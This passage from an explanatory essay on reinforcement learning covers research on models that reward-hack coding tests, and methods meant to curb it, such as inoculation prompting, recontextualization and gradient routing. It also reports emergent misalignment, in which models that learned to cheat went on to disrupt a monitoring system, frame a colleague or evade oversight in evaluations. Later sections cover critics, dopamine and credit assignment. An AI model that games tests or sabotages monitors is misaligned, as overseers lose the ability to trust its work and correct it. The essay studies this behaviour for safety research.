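It fits the results from other models. Azarbal and her co-authors trained three more OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions, again without the urging. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated a lot, cheated less. For a model that solves only 40% of the problems honestly, the push towards honesty would be 0.6 instead of 0.1. Every model still cheated more after this training than after training on the same solutions with the original prompt.

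A rival explanation is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by another copy of the same model, even when the text seems unrelated to the trait. This works mainly between copies of the same model, so it can't easily explain the effect on GPT-4o or the GPT-4.1 models. It may explain part of the effect on GPT-4o-mini, where the increase was largest.

The experiment was also limited to one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. It had no control trained on the answers with the reasoning removed, so something in the code itself could have carried part of the effect. Azarbal agreed that this control would be very useful. The post describes the training and test problems as coming from the same distribution, but one commenter pointed out that removing every dishonest response from training makes the two different. The post also reports that training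 on honest solutions with the urging to cheat removed produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on nothing but cheats. That comparison is misleading because the ordinary training kept the prompt that asked for cheating, and such a prompt can limit what a model learns from cheats.

Turner called the result a win for the view that reward reinforces the computations behind an action, which he said had let him predict that the research direction would succeed. Critics replied that people had worried well before 2022 about models that earn high reward for the wrong reasons, and that anyone who thought through a policy-gradient update would have expected the result. Turner conceded that his prediction had been less precise than a bet that suspicious reasoning would generalise. The critics are right that the direction of the effect was predictable, at least for written reasoning, which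 is part of what the update reinforces. But neither side had predicted that the effect would be strong enough to outweigh a training set of entirely honest answers. According to the post, this mechanism is almost certainly not why the leading models cheat today.

### Changing the prompt between writing and training

If a model trains on its own answers under the prompt that produced them, with no selection among them, the training updates cancel out on average. If it instead trains on those answers under a different prompt, the updates no longer cancel, and the model learns to behave under the new prompt more as it did under the original one.

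The perfect-labels experiment took answers written under a prompt that encouraged cheating and trained on them under a more innocent one. *Recontextualization*, from a later 2025 paper by Azarbal and another group of colleagues, deliberately uses the same effect in reverse. As Africa and Holmes (2026) summarise it in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, the model writes its answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and then trains on them under prompts that permit it. The answers are better behaved than the training prompt calls for, so the update teaches good behaviour even where the prompt would allow bad.

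*Inoculation prompting* trains a model on answers that contain a bad behaviour, with an added instruction asking for that behaviour. Two groups published the method in October 2025 in papers with the same main title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to school mathematics problems, all rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When each training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals. Asking for capitals instead had the opposite effect. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time, but when the instruction was added to the Spanish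 half alone, the trained model reliably answered in French.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to cheating by training models on solutions that hard-coded the expected test results, under prompts that asked for hard-coding. In all four of their settings, models learned less of the bad behaviour without losing much of the ability the training was meant to teach. Prompts that brought out more of the behaviour before training were also better at keeping models from learning it.

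A simple example shows why permission can have this effect. Let the score for cheating be b + w × c, where b is a general tendency to cheat, w is the influence of a request to cheat, and c is 1 if the prompt makes that request and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model cheats 10% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 90% when asked to, then trains on cheating answers with a learning rate of 1.

| | Training under an ordinary prompt | Training under a prompt that asks for cheating |
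|---|---|---|
| Probability of cheating in training, at the start | 10% | 90% |
| Increase in b from the first answer | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cheating under an ordinary prompt after one answer | 21% | 11% |
| Cheating under an ordinary prompt once the model cheats 98% of the time in training | 98% | 21% |

The request helps by making cheating likely before training starts, which leaves less to learn, and by taking half the credit for what the model does learn. Tan and colleagues make the first point, arguing that the prompt makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model globally. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a 2026 paper on a related method, describes something closer to the second, that inoculation cuts the connection between the flawed part of the reward and the model's behaviour in deployment. The small model also suggests that inoculation should only slow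 the growth of the general tendency, not stop it.

Later measurements are consistent with this. After Africa and Holmes fine-tuned a Qwen model on hard-coded solutions to short Python problems, it hard-coded 96.3% of its solutions to new problems. When they trained it with an inoculation prompt and some clean examples mixed in, it hard-coded only 4.9% and wrote correct code 65.4% of the time. The clean examples may account for part of the improvement. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models solve arithmetic puzzles and can tamper with the file that checks their answers. Two Qwen models cheated almost every time during training, when the prompt hinted at this loophole, but almost never once the hint was removed.

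Inoculation has less effect on other behaviours. Africa and Holmes also trained models on sycophantic answers, which agree with a user's wrong solution to a mathematics problem. Inoculation with clean examples reduced sycophancy from 29.8% to 17.7% in Qwen, but only from 14.9% to 14.7% in an OLMo model. They also cite Wong and colleagues, who found that inoculation gave only partial protection against cheating in reinforcement learning.

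### How cheating spreads to other conduct

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated ways, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code also became more likely to express hostility to humans. Training a model to cheat can have the same effect. It can also make the model cheat in more serious ways. According to the forum post *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, training GPT-4.1 to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm raised its rate of successful cheating on tasks with serious harm from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight raised cheating that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. All of these tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the jump from minor to serious harm may be smaller than it sounds.

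In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that this can happen through ordinary reward. They trained models by reinforcement learning on the company's own coding tasks. The models were rewarded for passing tests, which they could do without solving the problem, for instance by ending the program before any test could fail. They had first learned that such cheats existed, either from their prompt or from fine-tuning on invented documents about them. The models that took up cheating then behaved badly in evaluations unrelated to passing tests, such as one where they could disrupt a monitoring system and another where they could frame a colleague.

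Anthropic also tried a training prompt that described cheating as acceptable. The models still cheated but showed much less of the other misconduct. Training rewarded the same acts in both cases, so the reinforced action alone does not determine what a model becomes disposed to do elsewhere. Africa and Holmes note that Anthropic has since used this method, called inoculation, in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

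In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the study with open models. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three built-in loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. Under most training settings, all four models learned to cheat anyway.

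The misconduct that followed was much less consistent. The worst Olmo model in this version misbehaved in an average of 6.4% of cases across six evaluations and framed the colleague 27% of the time. The larger GPT-OSS model hardly changed. When models learned about the loopholes from documents instead, one run of the smaller Olmo model misbehaved in an average of 12.8% of cases. It framed the colleague 65% of the time, which accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points. A second run that differed only in its random seed framed the colleague 39% of the time. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat from the documents.

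Golechha and colleagues also trained the smaller Olmo model under six versions of the prompt, ranging from one that asked it to cheat to one that forbade cheating. The model learned to cheat under all six, soonest when the prompt asked it to. But the permissive prompts did not clearly reduce other misconduct, and the rates of disrupting the monitor and framing the colleague were highest under inoculation prompts. The experiment did not reproduce Anthropic's result, but it isn't strong evidence against it, because misconduct was fairly rare in these models anyway and each prompt was run only once.

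Many training procedures include a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Golechha and colleagues found that with a higher penalty, the Olmo models more often tried to solve the problem properly in their written reasoning, then cheated without having mentioned it there. They suggest that this could be why some runs showed less misconduct. That is roughly what Turner would expect, since reward can't reinforce reasoning about cheating that the model never wrote. But misconduct didn't fall in the smaller Olmo model, where it averaged 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with the higher one.

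### Different computations or a different character

There are two main explanations of why permission changes what a model learns from cheating. The first is that reward gives credit to whatever produced the cheating. If the model was told not to cheat, reward strengthens whatever made it override its instructions, whereas if it had permission, reward strengthens following instructions. The second explanation is that training changes which kind of assistant the model plays. Its training text contains many kinds of character, and cheating against instructions is typical of the dishonest ones, while cheating on request is not.

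Tan and colleagues favour something like the second explanation. One of their datasets contained only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it caused some emergent misalignment, although the answers were harmless. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example substantially reduced this misalignment, as it did with datasets of insecure code and of cheating. They suggest that the model treats the data as evidence of ill intent, which the instruction accounts for. When tested without the instruction, the models trained with it still wrote insecure code or cheated, so the inoculation reduced the general misalignment but left the narrow habit.

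The dataset supplied these answers, so no malicious computation in the model had produced them. This is a problem for the claim that training strengthens only the computations that led to the action. It is less of a problem for the weaker version, in which training can also strengthen computations that were active but didn't contribute to the action.

The instruction's meaning clearly matters. Telling the model that its code often contains a subtle error protected against the effects of insecure code, but a similar instruction that didn't mention the error did not. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals. An inoculation prompt that relied on such an association worked only after this training. Both explanations are consistent with these results, though, because a prompt that doesn't bring out the behaviour can neither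 make it less surprising nor be credited with it. Africa and Holmes also cite a study that attributes part of the protection to training under a fixed prompt, regardless of its content.

Training on documents can change what a model believes about assistants without rewarding any act. Researchers at Anthropic found that fine-tuning on synthetic documents about cheating changed how often a model cheated, mostly within the first 64 steps, or about 59 million tokens. Golechha and colleagues found that their documents alone made two of the four models misbehave more, before any reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic had seen no such increase in its own study. Both findings favour the second explanation. However, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on documents does not inoculate a model against emergent misalignment from cheating. If a general belief about cheating were enough,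 documents should work in place of the prompt, though they may instil beliefs too weakly to matter.

The misalignment that remains after inoculation is easier to explain if credit is tied to a context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction and found that the model still gave misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts. Africa and Holmes cite a further finding that statements built like an inoculation prompt can bring out misalignment even when they mean the opposite. A model that had simply concluded it was a good assistant following an odd request should not behave like this. Tan and colleagues noticed a similar effect with the prompt "You write insecure code", which they had not used in training, and could not explain it.

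The inoculated Qwen model hard-coded 4.9% of its solutions under ordinary prompts, but 75.6% when the prompt contained a request for hard-coding or something close to one. The original model hard-coded 31.5% under the same prompts, so training had strengthened the habit and tied it to the request. Africa and Holmes tried to stop users from triggering bad behaviour this way. They replaced the English instruction with a newly invented token, which they trained to stand for the behaviour and removed before deployment. After training on reckless advice about extreme sports, an ordinarily inoculated Qwen model gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when a user typed the English instruction. For a model inoculated with the invented token, the figure was 0.1%. Their tests indicate that the behaviour is still in the network and can be triggered by inputs that users can't type. Using access to the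 weights to search for prompts brought part of it back in two of the three models, though not in Qwen.

*Gradient routing* controls the credit directly by sending the updates from flagged examples into a separate set of weights, which the developer later deletes. In Africa and Holmes's comparison on Python problems, an OLMo model trained this way hard-coded only 5.0% of its solutions when prompted to, compared with 80.9% after inoculation and 40.1% in the original model. But it wrote correct code 49.9% of the time, compared with 60.3% after inoculation. The method is also less reliable. On the same problems, a Qwen model trained this way wrote correct code only 0.1% of the time.

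## How a learned critic supplies the reinforcement

GRPO gives every word of an answer the same credit, based on a score given at the end. Many other methods train a second function, the critic, to predict the return from each situation the agent reaches. A rise in this prediction strengthens the action just taken, and a fall weakens it, so the policy receives reinforcement even at steps that bring no reward. Much of what shapes the policy therefore comes from the learned critic, and only indirectly from the reward function.

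### A two-step chain

Critics usually learn by temporal-difference learning. After each step, the algorithm calculates the temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s is the old situation, s′ is the new one, r is the reward received on the way, γ is the discount factor, and V is the critic's estimate of the return. As *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* explains the idea, if the estimate suddenly rises and the rise was predictable, the earlier situations were undervalued. The algorithm therefore corrects V(s) by adding a fraction of the error, called the step size.

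Suppose an agent goes from situation S1 to S2, and from S2 to food worth 1, which ends the trial. Both values start at 0, the step size is 0.5, and there is no discounting.

| Trial | Error on reaching S2 | Error on reaching the food | V(S1) afterwards | V(S2) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.688 | 0.938 |
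| 10 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.989 | 0.999 |

On the first trial the food is completely unexpected, so V(S2) rises to 0.5. On the second trial, reaching S2 produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, although no reward has arrived.

In an *actor-critic* system, this error also trains the policy, which is the actor. It takes the place of R − b in the policy-gradient update:

Δθ = α δ ∇log π(a|s)

Suppose the agent had two equally likely actions in S1 and took the one that leads to S2. With a learning rate of 1, the error on the second trial raises that action's probability from 0.5 to 0.622. The reward for the step was 0, so the food influenced the choice in S1 only through the critic. If the agent keeps taking the same route, the values of S1 and S2 both climb from 0 to 1. Each error raises a value by half the error's size, so the errors on reaching S2 eventually add up to 2, as do the errors on reaching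 the food. The first action therefore gets as much total reinforcement as the second, but gets it later.

### Cues and achievements as reinforcers

Once the critic predicts the food perfectly, eating it produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A fully predicted reward strengthens nothing in either the policy or the critic. The total reward an agent has received is therefore a poor guide to what it has come to value, because a few surprising rewards early on can matter more than thousands of expected ones later.

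Meanwhile, S2 has itself become a reinforcer. Psychologists call this a *conditioned reinforcer*. In 1943, Clark Hull proposed that conditioned reinforcement spreads backwards from a goal, which would explain how animals learn from rewards that come long after the act. Experiments supported this by showing that a delay harms learning less when regular cues fill it.

A conditioned reinforcer can turn another stimulus into a reinforcer without any further reward. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, so the tone's value is 1. The experimenter then plays the tone after a light but withholds the food. The light's value rises and then falls, a pattern that real animals also show. With a step size of 0.5, the light's value rises to 0.5 on the first trial. The tone's value halves on every trial because no food follows, and this lowers the light's value from the third trial on.

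In Kamin's blocking experiment, rats that already feared a noise learned little about a light that came on with it. Temporal-difference learning, unlike the Rescorla-Wagner rule, predicts that a new cue will escape blocking if it starts before the trained one, and that the trained cue will gradually lose strength as the new cue gains it. Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham confirmed this in rabbits in 1987.

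The same mechanism may explain why the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests went on collecting keys they didn't need. The agents were trained with PPO, which normally trains a critic. Keys regularly came before rewards, so the critic's estimate would have risen whenever an agent picked up a key, and that rise would have reinforced picking up keys.

### When the critic is wrong

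The critic's estimates stand in for rewards that have not arrived yet, so its mistakes affect what the policy learns. Suppose an agent in a hallway can turn left or right. Each turn leads to a green room, but only the left-hand room contains food worth 1. The policy can tell left from right, but the critic's only input is colour. If the agent has turned each way equally often, the critic values the hallway and both rooms at 0.5. The error on entering either room is then 0, so it does not reinforce turning left over turning right.

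The same critic would not cause this harm if it were used only as a baseline. If the algorithm subtracted 0.5 from the whole return, turning left would get +0.5 and turning right −0.5. A wrong baseline only makes learning noisier, but a wrong prediction used in place of later rewards can change what the agent learns. Engineers often accept this risk because temporal-difference errors vary less from sample to sample than full returns do, which speeds up learning.

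A critic can also overrate a situation. If it values an empty room at 0.8, it reinforces the action of entering. The negative error comes one step later, when no reward arrives, and weakens whatever the agent did inside the room instead of the choice to enter. The critic usually corrects its estimate with experience, but only if its inputs distinguish the empty room from better ones.

What an agent comes to value may therefore depend on the critic's concepts as well as the policy's. Udell admitted that shard theory has difficulty explaining how adults get better at recognising their mistakes without any new reward. A critic that draws on a person's world model could explain this, because its judgements can improve as the model does. It could also assign value to abstract things, such as justice, that no inborn circuit detects. Such a critic wouldn't explain how someone recognises a mistake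 years later, when the thoughts that led to it are gone.

### Dopamine

In the 1980s and early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's group recorded neurons in monkeys' brains that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. In one task, a monkey had to press a lever after a light came on to get a drop of apple juice. At first, many of the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. With training, they came to fire the burst when the light came on, and no longer did so for the juice. The group then added a cue that came on one second before the light and showed which of two levers to press, and the burst shifted to that cue. When a monkey pressed the wrong lever and got nothing, the neurons fired less than usual when the juice would have come.

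Temporal-difference errors behave similarly. In the two-step chain, the error starts at the food and then moves back to S2. Once the critic has learned the value of S1, an unexpected appearance of S1 produces an error of nearly 1. Omitting the food produces an error of −1. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that dopamine neurons broadcast this error to the rest of the brain. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) report that 55 to 80% of the neurons in the original experiments fitted the pattern. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that the match is also quantitative in at least one task with several steps.

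Recordings can't establish that the bursts cause learning, but optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, let researchers test this directly. *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* found that brief activation, like the roughly 200-millisecond response to a natural reward, was enough to reinforce an action. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes mice that learned to press a lever for this kind of stimulation. Some kept pressing even when it came with a foot shock.

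Steinberg and colleagues (2013) used a version of Kamin's blocking procedure with a reward in place of the shock. When they stimulated rats' dopamine neurons as the fully predicted reward arrived, the rats learned about the added cue after all. Dudhabhate and Costa point out that the theory predicts this result if the stimulation acts as an artificial surprise. Other researchers have found that briefly inhibiting the neurons has the effect of a negative error.

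The experiment closest to the second trial of the chain is one by Maes and colleagues, described in *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine*. Rats first learned that a tone predicted food, and then a light came on before the tone. The researchers inhibited dopamine neurons at the change from light to tone, and the rats later responded less to the light as a sign of food. So dopamine at that moment must have contributed to learning about the light, even though the trigger was a cue and not food.

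However, the rats might have learned that the tone follows the light without the light gaining any value of its own. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments that favour this reading. The researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats were learning which events followed which. The rats associated the cues with the later events, whether those were rewards or worthless cues, but the cues did not gain value themselves. This complicates Pope and Turner's account, which attributes the world model to predictive learning and values to reward. If dopamine contributes to both, the brain separates the two processes less neatly than their account does.

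Other findings also disagree with the theory. When a reward comes early, the simplest version predicts a dip in firing at the time it was due, but no dip appears. Dudhabhate and Costa add that the activity of many dopamine neurons doesn't resemble prediction errors at all, and that some neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar value. Dopamine release can also ramp up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. A small change to the theory, making value rise ever more steeply near the goal, can account for these ramps. Learning without any reinforcement is harder to explain, and Dudhabhate and Costa think the field will either substantially improve the temporal-difference account or abandon it.

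Strong evidence shows that dopamine can reinforce actions and that surprise affects the dopamine signal. The evidence that the signal is a single number measuring value is much weaker. The brain may still have something like an actor and a critic. One hypothesis places the critic in the ventral part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, and the actor in the dorsal part, since dopamine neurons reach both.

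### Rewards for progress

Designers often supply intermediate reinforcement by hand, adding rewards for progress to the reward function. These added rewards can badly misdirect the agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, recall a simulated bicycle that earned reward for moving closer to its goal. The agent learned to circle the goal and collect reward indefinitely without arriving.

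In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add such rewards safely. The designer gives every situation a number Φ, called its potential, and each step earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent now gets extra reward when the potential rises and loses reward when it falls. Suppose there is no discounting and the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres. Riding from 10 metres away to 5 adds 5 to the reward, and riding back subtracts 5, so circling adds nothing. Over a whole episode, all the potentials cancel except the first and last. If the last is always 0, the total extra reward is minus the starting potential, whatever the agent did in between. The extra reward therefore can't affect which policy is best.

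The temporal-difference error has exactly this form, with the critic's estimate V as the potential. Without discounting, the remaining errors in an episode add up to the actual return minus V(s), so even a bad critic acts only as a baseline. The agent in the hallway failed because its policy learned from one error at a time, and the later error that would have revealed the food never affected the decision to turn.

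The guarantee covers the best policy but not the habits an agent picks up while learning. If shard theory is right about the order of learning, two reward functions with the same best policy could produce agents with different values.

### Means treated as ends

Marklund and colleagues use a simple example to show how much damage an unsafe reward for progress can do. An agent moves between three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the middle state gives -1, and the goal gives a large reward M. The agent can reach the goal only through the middle state, where it can also choose to stay. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state and usually has to wait there a long time before it can try again.

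Suppose M is 100 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose that, to encourage progress, the designer writes a reward function that gives 5 in the middle state instead of −1. Under this function, cycling earns 105 every 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying in the middle state earns 5 per step. The best policy is then to stay there forever, but its true average is −1 per step, the worst possible. Any reward above about 0.99 in the middle state, roughly a hundredth of the reward at the goal, has the same effect. A potential would prevent this, because staying in one place doesn't change the potential.

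Reward functions that systems learn from people can have the same flaw. In a common method, people choose between two short clips of behaviour, and the algorithm assumes that they judge only what happens in the clips. But people also consider where each clip leaves the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge one-step clips this way, then with unlimited data and suitable comparisons the algorithm learns the value function and treats it as the reward. They suspect this happened when Ibarz and colleagues used a learned reward function to train an agent on the video game Montezuma's Revenge in 2018. The agent stayed at the top of a ladder that leads towards a key it needs.

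Another hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose reward is learned from choices between transcripts of real therapy. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a step towards a cure, so the system would probably be rewarded for it. Once cured, the patient leaves and the system gets no further reward. The therapist could therefore get the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise and never moving on.

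According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable when it has both high-reward states that the agent can't visit often and promising states, unrewarding in themselves, where it can stay as long as it likes. Their theorem about slight errors covers only the three-state example, though, and they have not yet shown how common the problem is in realistic settings. The theorem also describes the best policy under a flawed reward, and a trained agent may never find that policy. An agent that has to find the middle state by chance could just as easily get stuck somewhere else.

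Replacing the value of a state with the advantage of an action avoids the problem in theory. Knox and colleagues (2024) note that the best policies stay the same when the reward is the exact advantage under the best policy. But their agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated that advantage.

The key-collecting agents also treated a means as an end, even though their reward function never rewarded keys. Leaving means out of the reward function therefore doesn't prevent an agent from learning to pursue them as ends.

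### Shards and value functions

Some people who come to shard theory from reinforcement learning think shards are just what a learned value function looks like in detail. In their view, the juice shard is the part of the child's value estimate that rises when a plan leads to juice. They question whether shard theory predicts anything beyond what we'd expect from a critic that is a neural network, since large networks often respond differently in different contexts.

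The comparison works well for an agent that chooses by consulting its value estimates, but less well when a separate policy makes the choices. Deleting the critic from a trained actor-critic system leaves the agent's behavior unchanged, so whatever makes it pursue juice must be in the policy. The critic helped to build that tendency, but training that compared rewards with a plain average could have built it too.

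A value function predicts the return and can be wrong, whereas a shard influences choices, so the two can differ. Suppose the critic of a key-collecting agent learns that spare keys add nothing to the return. If the detour to pick one up doesn't reduce the return, the prediction error is 0 and the policy doesn't change. The agent therefore keeps collecting spare keys, even though its critic assigns them no value.

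Equating shards with the value function would also make Turner's forecast about reward harder to defend. An accurate estimate of the return from pressing the robot's reward button would be very high, so a robot that chose actions by such estimates would press it. Turner's robot can leave the button alone if its policy chooses without using the critic, or if its critic has never learned from a press and underestimates the return.

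Shard theory goes beyond the idea of a learned value function by claiming that the influences on a choice are at least partly separate and that each grew from its own history of reinforcement. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied partly supports this, because they could adjust the pull of the cheese and of the corner separately. They found those influences by examining how the policy chose its moves, without treating them as predictions of return.

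Language models can be trained with PPO, which normally uses a learned critic, or with GRPO, which does not. With either method, only the policy writes the answers that users see. Training the same model on the same rewards with PPO and with GRPO could test whether a critic's mistakes have a lasting effect on what the model pursues.

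## How credit is spread over time

In the two-step chain, the critic could not reinforce the first action until the second trial. With five actions before the food, it could not do so until the fifth. Most algorithms avoid this delay by letting a single reward reinforce several earlier actions at once. The discount factor, the eligibility trace and multi-step estimates of the advantage determine how far back the reward's effect reaches, and so which of the learner's earlier computations it can strengthen.

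### The discount factor

With a discount factor γ, the return from step t is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward that follows the action at step t. Suppose an agent takes five actions and then receives a reward of 1. If γ is 0.9 and there is no baseline, the five actions get credit of 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The first action gets about two-thirds as much reinforcement as the last.

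Small changes in γ make a large difference over longer delays. A reward loses half its weight after about 7 steps if γ is 0.9, 69 if it is 0.99, and 693 if it is 0.999.

Many textbooks treat the discount as part of the task, so that later rewards really are worth less. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) instead treat it as a setting of the training algorithm, while the true aim is the undiscounted total reward. They discount to reduce noise. The rewards that follow an action also depend on everything else the agent does, which makes it hard to isolate the action's own effect.

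To describe that effect, they define a response function, which gives the difference an action makes to the expected reward l steps later:

χ(l) = E[rₜ₊ₗ | sₜ, aₜ] − E[rₜ₊ₗ | sₜ]

The advantage of the action is the sum of these differences, each multiplied by γˡ. Differences that come much later than 1/(1 − γ) steps after the action, or 100 steps if γ is 0.99, therefore get almost no weight. This matters little if the action's effects have died out by then, but if its main effect comes that late, the action gets almost no credit for it, however accurate the critic is.

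### Traces and multi-step estimates

An eligibility trace is a fading record of what the agent has recently done. Each weight in the policy has its own trace e, which changes at every step:

eₜ = γλeₜ₋₁ + ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

Δθ = α δₜ eₜ

Here λ is the trace parameter, a number between 0 and 1, and δ is the critic's temporal-difference error. Each error changes each weight in proportion to that weight's remaining trace. Williams's running total of eligibilities is the special case in which the traces do not fade.

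Suppose λ is 0.8, γ is still 0.9, and the critic still predicts 0 everywhere. The only error is then the 1 at the end. Each action's trace is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for every step since the action, so the five actions, from first to last, get credit of 0.269, 0.373, 0.518, 0.72 and 1.

Algorithms that learn from whole batches of experience, such as PPO, usually calculate this credit after the fact with generalized advantage estimation:

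Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

If the weights stay the same during an episode, this adds up to the same policy update as the trace. Schulman and colleagues derive the formula from multi-step estimates, which use some real rewards and then rely on the critic for the rest. The two-step estimate, for example, is

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²V(sₜ₊₂) − V(sₜ)

Generalized advantage estimation takes a weighted average of the one-step advantage estimate, the two-step estimate and so on, with each weight λ times the one before. Only the one-step estimate counts if λ is 0, and the result is the full discounted return minus V(sₜ) if λ is 1.

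The last column of this table shows what happens once the critic has learned that the situation before the fifth action is worth 1, while it still values the others at 0:

| Action | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0 | λ = 0.8, critic partly trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.269 | 0 | 0.336 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.373 | 0 | 0.467 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.518 | 0 | 0.648 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

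The critic now predicts the reward by the fifth action, so that action gets no credit. The prediction error occurs one step earlier, which leaves more credit for the other four actions.

Lowering γ or λ reduces noise but can bias the update. A λ below 1 does so only if the critic is wrong, while a γ below 1 does so even if the critic is perfect. A higher λ makes the policy less dependent on the critic. In the earlier hallway example, one-step errors never reinforced the left turn, which leads to the food. With a λ of 0.8 and no discounting, the error of 0.5 on finding the food would credit the left turn with 0.4, and the right turn would get −0.4.

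Schulman and colleagues tried different values of γ and λ on simulated robots. For a two-legged figure learning to walk, the best results came with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. The simulation ran at 100 time steps a second, so the discount let credit reach back only one or two seconds, although an attempt could last 20. This was enough for a stable gait, presumably because the effects of a bad step soon appear. A λ of 0 performed poorly in their experiments.

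### What a short or long reach strengthens

If credit fades quickly, reward mostly strengthens the last few steps before it, along with whatever else was happening then. This is a problem for Turner's story about pizza. The person may have decided half an hour before the first bite to go out with friends. If the brain strengthens only what was running in the last thirty seconds, as Udell suggested, the taste of the pizza should strengthen reaching for the slice but not the decision to go. The decision could still gain strength if seeing friends had already become a reinforcer, or if the person was thinking about them while eating.

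A longer reach includes the decision, but also everything in between. Suppose that one action in a long episode made the reward possible and came 50 steps before it, and that the critic still predicts 0. The decisive action's share of the credit depends on how much credit fades per step:

| Factor per step (γλ) | Credit for the decisive action | Total credit for all actions | Decisive action's share |
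|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 10 | 0.05% |
| 0.98 | 0.364 | 50 | 0.73% |
| 0.999 | 0.951 | 1,000 | 0.10% |

The decisive action's share of the credit is highest at a setting of about 0.98, but even there it is less than 1%. The rest goes to actions that didn't affect the outcome. With a suitable baseline, most of that misplaced credit cancels over many episodes, except where an irrelevant action always accompanies the decisive one. When credit reaches further back in time, it falls on more irrelevant actions, so the agent needs more episodes to cancel it.

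If shard theory is right, agents trained on the same rewards with different values of γλ should come to value somewhat different things. A low γλ should favour features present just before the reward, such as the sight of the shelf where the robot puts the cup. With a higher γλ, features from early in the episode should matter more, including some that have nothing to do with the reward. A good critic would narrow the difference, because its value estimate changes as soon as the agent takes the decisive action. Schulman and colleagues show that with an exact value function, the whole effect of an action appears in the error at that step.

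### Discounting in training and impatience in the agent

The discount factor is part of the training rule and is not an input to the trained policy, so we can't infer from it alone whether the policy behaves impatiently.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait ten steps for a reward of 2. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70 in training, so the agent learns to take the 1. The agent can behave impatiently like this without its network representing delay. If the smaller reward was always on the left, the agent may only have learned to go left. In that case, it would wait ten steps for the 2 if the rewards were swapped.

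An agent can also learn the same choice without discounting. If each step of waiting carries a 10% risk that the episode ends, the larger reward is again worth 0.70 on average. Someone who watched only the trained agents could not tell which had learned with a discount.

An agent trained with a steep discount may still plan far ahead. A child who has come to want juice may be able to plan for juice tomorrow, although no reward ever reinforced what the child did a day earlier. The update formula doesn't specify how a learned want will affect choices when the delay is longer than any in training. The want may weaken as the delay grows, or it may favour any plan that ends in juice, however long the plan takes.

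Pope and Turner remark that people may appear to discount future rewards without calculating a discount. This would happen if they wanted things most when those things were close. Udell's drinker seems to care far more about the next few minutes than about tomorrow, but the sight of the drink may be changing his behaviour, rather than a calculation about time.

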